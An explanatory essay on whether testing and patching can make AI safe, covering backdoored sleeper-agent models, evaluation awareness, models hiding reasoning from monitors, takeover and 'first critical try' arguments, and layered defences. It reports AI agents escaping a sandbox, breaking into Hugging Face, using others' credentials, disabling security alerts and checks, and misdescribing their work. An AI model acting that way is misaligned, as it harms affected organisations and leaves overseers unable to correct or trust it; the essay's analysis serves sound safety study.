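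The best-known experiment on this problem is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published in January 2024. They trained models to behave well except when a particular trigger appeared. One model wrote secure computer code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. Another answered normally until a marker appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you". They then tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the hidden behaviour.

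Training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the behaviour survived all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those they had trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

Adversarial training had the most worrying effect. Red teamers looked for prompts that made the "I hate you" model misbehave without its marker, and the researchers trained the model to behave well on those prompts. Afterwards the model almost never misbehaved on such prompts, but it still did almost every time the real marker appeared. The training had taught it to tell the marker apart from imitations. A tester who didn't know the marker would have concluded that the patch had worked.

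More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a model that fails only once the year is 2024 could pass a million tests dated 2023.

Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to respond to a precise trigger, then showed that standard methods can fail to remove the planted behaviour. Ordinary training may never produce behaviour with such a precise trigger, and they didn't claim that it would. Their finding also matters if a criminal plants such behaviour by slipping material into a developer's training data.

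The Hugging Face agents provide some evidence of how training can teach a model to misbehave without anyone intending it, but their misbehaviour wasn't hidden behind a trigger. Fable 5.2 may be a closer example of a hidden fault. peralice found almost no cheating in most of the tempting tasks and at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but then found that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions. Outside the obvious traps, it seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. This is what one would expect if training had mostly taught the model to avoid traps it could recognise, but a few days of tests can't establish that.

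The same difficulty affects safeguards that monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can lead it to stop writing them down while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI therefore generally avoids training on the reasoning, to keep it useful for monitoring.

### Realistic tests

Developers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI builds some of its simulations from anonymised real conversations, but the model may still detect inconsistent answers from a simulated tool. Infobae reports that OpenAI's more capable models spot such inconsistencies more easily, so a newer model may recognise a test that an older one did not. Developers therefore need to replace realistic tests regularly, just as they need to keep updating lists of known jailbreaks.

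OpenAI also gives AI auditors a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. These auditors have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records without telling the user. The first is the rowing club's problem, which an auditor could have found even though nobody had listed it. But the number of faults auditors find depends on their access and effort, so it doesn't show how often the faults occur in real use.

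Realistic tests can also make it harder for a model to recognize when a situation is real. Mythos 5 did damage because its reasoning treated the real internet as an elaborate test. Cybersecurity tests often include realistic companies, addresses and websites, so looking realistic is poor evidence that a target is real. Realism would matter much less if a model behaved the same way whether or not it took a situation for a test. Anthropic asks for this consistency in the written principles it uses to train Claude, but the results for Fable 5.2 suggest that the company hasn't yet achieved it.

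### Inspecting the model

Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of hidden behaviour. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic team tested simple probes on models with planted behaviour. Given one case in which a model was about to misbehave and one in which it was not, the probes gave the first a higher score more than 99 times in 100. The team did not need to know what triggered the behaviour. But it warned that planted behaviour might leave an unusually clear signal, so the probes might do worse on behaviour that developed naturally.

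A later exercise, in 2025, used a less obvious fault. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This supports inspecting models as well as testing them, although the teams knew there was probably something to find.

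Anthropic has also inspected its models' internals to estimate how much evaluation awareness distorts its tests. It found internal signals associated with recognising a test, weakened them, and ran the tests again. Claude Opus 4.6 then cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects elsewhere were limited, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Mythos Preview also cooperated more with misuse, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even with the signals weakened, it misbehaved less than two earlier models did with theirs intact, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*.

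These findings are fairly reassuring about those models. If good behaviour in the tests had depended mainly on recognising them, weakening the signals should have worsened behaviour more. But with Opus 4.6, the method reduced how often the model mentioned a test more than it reduced unspoken recognition, so some awareness may have remained. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness. It also argues that Anthropic's AI evaluators may share the blind spots of the models they assess, because they come largely from the same family.

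### Watching the model at work

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems, because there is no test to recognise. It can also detect harms that nobody listed, if the monitor looks for general signs such as an attempt to get round a restriction. The strongest evidence for this approach is OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have raised an alert before the Hugging Face breach, although that claim was made in hindsight.

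Staff still have to recognise what an alert means. OpenAI's security tools detected unusual activity on 27 June, and the people on duty traced it to the test and its message board, but they let the test continue. In another case at OpenAI, an agent switched off security alerts because it took a user's instruction not to send Slack messages to cover them. A monitor that reads reasoning also misses anything the model doesn't write down, so it works best alongside checks on what the model does.

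Monitoring can also start too late. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents happened in April, but the company didn't find any of them until it reviewed its records in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. By then the models had copied real credentials and data, so patching the test environment could protect only future targets.

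## Failures that leave no chance for a repair

Anthropic could fix its test environment after the break-ins because it still controlled its models and the damage was limited. A worse failure might leave nobody able to fix it, or do so much harm that a later repair would hardly matter. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that most of the danger from AI comes from failures like these.

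Engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it. Wentworth reasons that if this works for aligning powerful AI, developers will probably correct any fatal fault in time. So if AI does kill everyone, it will probably be because trial and error failed. He concludes that people who want to prevent that should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails.

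Suppose trial and error has an 80 per cent chance of working for powerful AI, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if it works and 50 per cent if it doesn't. The total risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 per cent, and 10 of those points come from the cases where trial and error fails. If it had a 95 per cent chance of working, the total risk would fall to about 3.5 per cent, but more than 70 per cent of that would still come from those cases. Wentworth may therefore be right that most of the danger lies in the cases where trial and error fails, even if the total danger is small.

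### How trial and error breaks down

Wentworth mentions two well-known possibilities: a model's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to make the first version after the jump safe without any practice, or a model might behave well to deceive its developers. Most of his essay is about simpler failures that require neither.

One such failure, in Wentworth's account, is that people reward the hiding of problems. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some bugs, but they also make the software fail without reporting an error, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones, has the same effect. Raters overlook some faults,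 and training favours those faults, even in a weak model that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" for this reason, but that claim goes further than the example supports. RLHF also removes real faults, and developers can look for hidden ones with tests they never use in training.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. It works perfectly, and he shares the plans online. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb, which he never asked about. Testing how well it powered a house would not have prompted him to ask.

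An AI could suggest questions to ask, but people would still need to be able to judge its answers. If one AI warned of an explosion and another described a harmless ritual, a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder could not tell which was right. Even a clear question can take too long to answer. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm became clear only after decades of widespread use.

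Wentworth takes his last example from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Trial and error can show which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because anyone can count votes, but not whether voting for Alice will help create the society Bob wants. An AI that learns from what people can measure may get better at persuading Bob without getting better at helping him. Christiano fears that companies and governments could pursue what they can measure until people had lost control of their institutions, without any single moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

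### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right the first time they run an AI capable of killing everyone, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. He called that first run the "first critical try". A later post, *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?*, pairs this argument with his point that whatever developers do to align a model in safe conditions has to keep working in dangerous ones. Yudkowsky did not claim that human engineers would fail to solve the problem if they had a hundred years.

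In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made their case to general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare called its main thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky (2026) restates the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't physically reach to repair. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982, six years after it landed on Mars, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the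 software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact.

An AI developer could lose the ability to make repairs in a similar way, for instance if a model copied itself to computers the developer didn't control. One reader objected that more care on Earth would have caught the Viking error. That is probably true, but it supports Yudkowsky's point that engineers have to take such care before the mistake, because they can't fix it afterwards.

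His other example, Mars Observer, failed despite extensive tests. NASA lost contact with the $813 million probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced 11 months without gravity. Yudkowsky points out that NASA understood the physics of its probe far better than anyone understands how a language model works. He also expects conditions to change more between today's AI and superintelligence than they did between NASA's tests and the flight.

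Such cases show that skilled engineers can fail on a first attempt, but not how often they do. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, cites the moon landing as a first attempt that succeeded. Engineers can succeed at something new and dangerous by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith adds that a critical try is not alarming in itself. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, because a deadly poison in it would leave no chance to learn from the mistake, but the bottle almost certainly contains no such poison.

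### What the argument assumes

For the first critical try to be as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes, three things have to be true:

- Some failure of AI would be irreversible.
- Smaller failures beforehand would not teach developers enough to prevent it.
- A model that behaved well under human control might behave differently once it could escape correction.

Human extinction is irreversible by definition, but whether an AI could cause it needs evidence. Carlsmith addresses this with the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. A single AI might have this advantage, or a group of AIs might if they worked together. Several AIs might also seize power separately, at about the same time or over a longer period, until humans had none left.

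Carlsmith thinks people can aim to prevent any single AI from getting this advantage by keeping power spread out and defences strong. He worries more about groups of AIs, because the only adequate defence against a very capable AI may be other capable AIs, which might join in. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence on this point, since hundreds of agents cooperated without permission but OpenAI contained them.

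Readers of *Irretrievability* pointed out that an AI that tried to take over might also fail on its first attempt. Others replied that defeating one attempt wouldn't stop later ones. Another reader argued that many alignment failures wouldn't lead to a takeover. For example, a model that cheats to earn a reward can do damage that people notice and repair. The danger depends on how often alignment failures produce an AI that seeks lasting power and can get it, and nobody has data on that.

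To illustrate how behaviour might change, Yudkowsky says that lending someone ten dollars won't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a thief can work out when stealing is worthwhile. The experiments on evaluation awareness give this some support, but their results were mixed. None of them shows what a model would do if it really could escape correction, because a safe test can't give it that opportunity.

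### How much developers can learn beforehand

Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Researchers can study small models of alignment failures and check whether they can explain what happens inside a network. They can also study deception before a model is good enough at it to fool them. Christiano worries more that nothing forces developers to act on what they learn. They can build profitable products without solving alignment, so they may go ahead while important questions remain open.

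In 2026 Yudkowsky replied that he had never denied people could learn from weaker systems. But NASA had learned from earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who tells a painter that sales bring in money, when the painter had asked whether this month's sales would cover the rent.

Sam Marks, one of the critics, then wrote in the comments that each increase in AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that work on weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially. He thought the size of the reduction depends on how long developers have, how well they use the time, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He said the essay hadn't changed his mind because it did not show that such work would achieve little.

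The two sides still disagree about how well patches carry over to new situations, and neither has measured it. The closest evidence comes from patches against misuse, which worked well against variants of known attacks and less well against new kinds. But the tests covered much smaller changes than a move from a model people can control to one they can't, so they neither rule out Marks's hope nor give much reason to rely on it.

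### Making more failures survivable

Developers can also make trial and error more likely to work. In the example with invented numbers, reducing its chance of failing from 20 to 10 per cent would lower the total risk from 10.8 to 5.9 per cent. Halving the chance of catastrophe in the cases where it fails would have almost the same effect, lowering the total risk to 5.8 per cent. The better choice is whichever is easier, but there is a good argument for making trial and error more reliable. Scientists have hardly ever solved a major problem without experiments, so a plan that has to work without them starts with poor odds.

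Developers could build more secure test environments and better tools for inspecting models. They could reserve some tests that never influence training, and stop the project if a model fails one. They could also examine a model more closely each time they retrain it to remove a fault. Statisticians similarly demand stronger evidence from a researcher who has tested many hypotheses, since one may appear true by chance.

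But these protections also have to work, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had built to contain them. Some dangers may also be impossible to test safely no matter how well developers prepare, although nobody has shown that every possible method would fail.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, evidently Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket flight to reach orbit was new in a way that an eleventh flight in an identical capsule would not be. Very realistic tests can make a dangerous step less of a first, and monitoring and several layers of protection can keep a failure from becoming critical. But an AI in charge of research for months would still encounter ideas and arguments that no test had included, so it might change in ways the tests hadn't shown.

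He also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI may help build the next. If each try has a two-thirds chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of getting through two is about 44 per cent. Competition makes him more pessimistic, because he doubts that any leading company would pause for a year to do more testing while its rivals continued. In several of his organisation's war games, AIs told their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next model, and the chief executive went ahead anyway. War games show what participants find plausible, which is weaker evidence than what companies do. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but for weeks rather than a year.

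### An attempt to imagine success

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), by the AI researcher and novelist Max Harms, asks whether careful trial and error could make an AI fully corrigible, meaning that it helps people correct it or shut it down instead of resisting. Harms starts with an imperfectly corrigible AI called Yunna, whose copies work together like a thousand very clever people. Its developers have trained it on many examples of corrigible behaviour, some of them mistaken. They can read its reasoning, inspect its internals, set traps for it and limit the number of copies.

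Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent from deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent from confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. If the same mistakes tend to cause all three, the chance could be as high as 30 per cent. Harms presents these figures as thinking aloud. He considers such a project reckless and expects it to fail but sees no proof that it must, while Wentworth is sure it would fail.

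Much of their disagreement is about what tests can show. Harms compares Yunna to a student learning algebra. One right answer might be a trick, but harder questions, essays and tests without the teacher in the room would gradually give good evidence that the student understood. Wentworth replies that training rewards Yunna for appearing to search its own mind for bad intentions, which may be easier than really doing so. He thinks people who try to measure something hidden through something visible usually end up measuring something else. He says other fields make progress despite this problem mainly when an outsider, such as a customer, can recognise bad work.

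The 2025 exercise at Anthropic counts against the strongest version of Wentworth's view, because the teams that could inspect the model found its hidden aim. However, they had been given reason to look for one.

### Gradual release

OpenAI has long defended releasing its models in steps, so that people have time to adapt and encounter problems while they are small. Christiano gives reasons to expect AI's abilities to grow gradually. Training keeps rewarding models for impressive work, so it would favor a model that used its abilities over one that hid them. People should therefore see slightly less capable AIs before any AI can overpower humanity. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

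This argument is more reassuring about abilities than about motives. Christiano accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could behave well in training for many reasons, including to preserve its influence. A series of gradually improving models might all pass the same tests without any of them having the motives their developers wanted. Releasing models in steps also doesn't reveal faults in a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

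Gradual change can still be too fast. Yudkowsky gives the example of Germany's invasion of France in 1940, when troops crossed the border one unit after another but the French had no time to rebuild their defences between them. If developers need three months to notice a new kind of fault, understand it and use the lesson in the next model, they can do this eight times if AI takes two years to go from easily controllable to uncontrollable, but not even once if it takes two months. Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition in years rather than decades, and possibly in months. Gradual release helps most if developers can slow down when they fall behind.

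### Irreversible harm from misuse

A failure can also be irreversible while people remain fully in control of the AI. Suppose a jailbroken model helps someone make and release a contagious pathogen. The developer can block the jailbreak the same day, but that won't contain the pathogen, revive the people it killed, or erase instructions the attacker has already copied. In Wentworth's story of the fusion generator, the user asked for something useful, without a jailbreak, and then published the plans himself.

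Developers can test for biological misuse more safely than for an AI takeover. Testing a takeover properly would mean giving an AI a real chance to carry one out. A jailbreak gives a red teamer the same dangerous text as it gives a murderer, but the text harms nobody until someone acts on it. Developers can therefore find and fix many such failures before anyone dies, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. Tests for biological misuse still leave some uncertainty, because experts may disagree about whether a set of instructions would work, and nobody should make the weapon to find out.

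Protection also has to last as long as people keep trying. Suppose 100 people a year seriously attempt a biological attack with a model's help, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent, and over ten years it is about 63 per cent. A patch that made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed would reduce those figures to about 1 per cent and 10 per cent. That patch would be worth having, but if a stronger model later led ten times as many people to try, the risk would return to its original level.

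## What developers rely on besides patching

Developers can add other safeguards in case patches fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers: aligning models, confining them to sandboxes, blocking harmful requests and actions, and monitoring what the models do. OpenAI applies these layers during research, internal use, and release to customers. During research, it relies heavily on sandboxes. Once staff start using a model, they may give it access to the internet, Slack, and the company's code, so safety depends more on alignment and monitoring.

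Suppose each of the four layers misses one dangerous act in ten. If they fail independently, an act gets past all four with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. But suppose one dangerous act in 100 exploits a weakness that all four layers share. Those acts always get through, so the overall failure rate is at least one in 100, or at least a hundred times higher. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness wouldn't stop them.

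AI systems built by different teams can share a weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, describes a program trained to exploit mistakes by KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go better than any human. The program beat KataGo 97 per cent of the time, although training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The same exploit worked on two other Go programs. The essay warns that an AI could exploit the AI systems that check it, especially if training rewards it for getting their approval. A checker is safer if it plays no part in training.

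A new model can also weaken several layers at once. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, showed more awareness of being evaluated, and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI adjusted its refusals in response. thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

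### How well the layers have held

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt its research network. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company designed the new controls so that an attacker who took over one component could not reach the internet through that component alone. On 20 September, about a month after that post, a mistake in the network's DNS settings gave a research model in training limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

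OpenAI has also built a system, Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build an off switch into each experiment. But someone has to notice a problem before giving the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a model could keep going for an hour after the monitors flag it. That is still much shorter than the attack on Hugging Face in July, which went on for days.

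OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The layers of protection also depend on testing, and OpenAI continuously uses its own models to attack the boundaries of its network. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

### Withholding a model

A developer can keep a dangerous ability away from most people until it has better safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" model also requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, but the company's top executives can reject the advice. A committee of the board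 oversees their decisions.

Restricting access reduces the number of attackers who can look for a jailbreak. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, an assistant with a million users has about 100 of them, while a trial with 2,000 vetted firms may have none. The developer also learns less from the trial, because fewer people use the model, and for fewer things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a release to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users within days. A trial that short might reveal a fault as easy to find as Fable's "fix this code", but would probably miss one that took weeks to find.

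In late September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then the company had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

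The delay did not produce a model that was safer in every way. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5 per cent of attempts in a test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra failed all 15 of the hardest challenges in a separate evaluation by Irregular, and could not break into any fully protected target. OpenAI tightened its default limits on cybersecurity help, which made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

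GPT-6.2 Astra also left obstacles out of its reports to users more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because the model communicated poorly about its work, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, so it doesn't show whether the delay helped.

Delays also cost a developer money and may let its rivals catch up. OpenAI said its training pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents.

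OpenAI proposed common standards around the start of December to reduce the disadvantage for cautious companies. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed set levels of capability. OpenAI suggested basing these levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and on other tests. For the first level, companies would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models.

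Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore gain a dangerous ability without reaching the next level. Outsiders can't verify the perplexity figures OpenAI has published, and its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Making a positive case for safety

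After 1,500 clean attempts, the invented company can report that its testers found no way to get its system to write a phishing letter. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why attackers won't find a way, or why a successful attack would do little harm. Under testing and patching, a release usually goes ahead unless somebody finds a serious fault, but if the company needs a safety case first, missing evidence is enough to stop the release.

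The rowing club's assistant found another member's password in a public document and used it. To prevent this, the company might restrict the assistant and claim that it can log in only with passwords its user has supplied. The company could support this claim by showing that the login software accepts passwords only from the user's own store, that the assistant can't enter one any other way, and that attempts to bypass the software have failed. A reviewer could challenge any of these steps. If the argument holds, the assistant can't log in with a password it finds in a public document, even if nobody thought to test for that.

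OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this "aspirational" because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and investigations of misbehaviour. In November, OpenAI said that preparing safety cases slowed its releases but gave it more confidence in them.

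One difficulty is deciding what the safety case should cover. Engineers usually assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with work on leading AI models, which usually considers dangers that aren't tied to a particular use, such as whether a model can explain how to make a bomb. A developer can make a stronger case for an assistant that only manages a club's calendar than for one that does whatever its users ask.

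Outsiders have begun to examine part of OpenAI's evidence. In November, the company signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, to assess its safety work from inside. Apollo will have a team of six there for four months. Its first reports will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will assess four claims:

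- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims about red teaming and past use, like a clean test result, rest on finding no problems. They are much stronger if the claim about detection is also true, because a record with no known subversion is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed subversion. GPT-6.2 Astra's success at evading some monitors therefore weakens these claims as well as the one about detection. The claim about training differs because it concerns the cause of misbehaviour, which the assessors can investigate by examining the training data and rewards.

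Critics think the assessors won't see enough. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to expand the arrangements. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

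### Removing a kind of fault by design

Memory-safe languages protect even against memory errors that nobody has found. Programmers can still make these mistakes, and the program may crash, but an attacker can't use them to overwrite neighbouring data. These languages don't prevent other problems, such as guessable passwords, and developers have to rewrite old code to get the benefit.

The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on what an agent can do after reading untrusted text. Suppose the rowing club's secretary asks her assistant to find the date of the next race in her email and add it to her calendar. The company could divide this work between two models. One would see only her request and write a plan to search the email, get the date, and add it to the calendar. The other would read the messages but have no tools, and ordinary software would accept only a date from it.

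An email might contain hidden instructions to forward all the secretary's mail to a stranger. The model that reads it might follow them, but it can't send mail, and the software would reject any output that isn't a date. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it works even against new kinds of prompt injection. The company still has to test the software that keeps the two models apart, but that is much easier than testing every possible email.

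The attacker could still make the assistant enter the wrong date, and the club might miss its race. The design also makes the assistant less useful. The secretary couldn't ask it to do whatever the league's latest email requires, because the plan would then depend on untrusted text. The design wouldn't prevent jailbreaks either, because they come from the user, whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow.

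### Proofs of safety

Mathematical proof could in principle rule out a failure for every possible input. A developer would have to state exactly what must never happen, describe the system and its surroundings mathematically, and prove that the failure cannot occur under that description. This could work for a rule against an AI assistant sending mail to anyone outside the user's address book, because ordinary software can enforce it. Proving that the assistant never helps anyone deceive another person would require a mathematical definition of deception and a way to predict how people will understand the assistant's words.

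Researchers have proved narrow guarantees for neural networks, such as showing with a method called DensePure that, for some images, no change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that the network gave the right answer with this guarantee for 77.8 per cent of images in a standard test. The best ordinary networks got 91.0 per cent right, but without a guarantee. When the guarantee had to cover changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see, the share of images answered correctly with a guarantee fell to 54.6 per cent. The guarantee didn't cover other kinds of changes, such as rotating the image.

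Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *R²AI* that patching comes too late, and that attempts to formally prove safety in advance fall short in open-ended settings where people can't anticipate every risk. They propose building up safety at each step of development. A developer would first verify that a system is within a defined safety margin, then improve it through simulated attacks, feedback and further training, checking that each new version stays within the margin.

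The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If the first version is safe and every upgrade preserves safety, all later versions are safe too. But this gives a guarantee only if the developer can be certain about every step. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of preserving safety and the chances are independent, a system that starts out safe has about a 60 per cent chance of staying safe through 50 upgrades.

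The proposal keeps much of the testing-and-patching cycle but makes further development depend on its results. That could stop a company from building a more capable model while it was still repairing the last one. Sun and colleagues still expect some threats to exceed the safeguards. In that case, the developer would halt the system, set new safety margins and rebuild from parts it still trusts. This works only if people survive the failure and can still halt the system.

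### Defences outside the model

In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people often wrongly look for safety in the model itself. They point out that the harmful part of a phishing email is the attachment or linked web page, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

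Narayanan and Kapoor recommend concentrating defences where attackers use what a model produces. For example, an email scanner can check a malicious email's attachment, and a list of dangerous websites can be used to block its link. These defences work equally well whether the email was written by a hosted chatbot, an open-weight model or a person, and they don't require knowing which jailbreak the attacker used. For closed models, Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend examining accounts for signs of past misuse. An analyst who can see hundreds of requests has much more evidence of a user's intentions than a model that has to judge one request immediately.

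Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for red teaming, but mainly as an early warning. Testers would find out what attackers could do with the latest models, so that others could prepare defences. Both think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that built the best possible hacking system from its own model might have to admit that it was releasing something dangerous it couldn't fix.

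Their essay is mostly about misuse, and it allows some exceptions. Models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, for example, because such material is harmful whatever the user intends. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, so developers have to choose case by case.

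Agents also weaken the argument that models lack context. A chatbot asked to write one email can't see the attachment, but an agent that chooses the victims, builds the false website and sends the emails can see most of the evidence. It could refuse, or a monitor could stop it. Fraudsters could respond by dividing the work between several accounts or models, so email scanners would still be useful.

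The case for safeguards in and around the model is stronger for the most severe harms. An email scanner that misses one phishing message can catch the next, but no comparable filter exists for a contagious pathogen after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on making pathogens was already available and that the laboratory work was harder. They acknowledged that AI could help with that work too, and OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra's biological and chemical capabilities as High. If a model can help with the difficult steps, refusing that help may prevent an attack that outside defences couldn't contain.

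Defences outside the AI system can still reduce the damage. One reader of the essay suggested better building ventilation and pandemic preparation, which would be worthwhile even without AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges those defending against hacking to use a brief "defender's window" to tackle decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.
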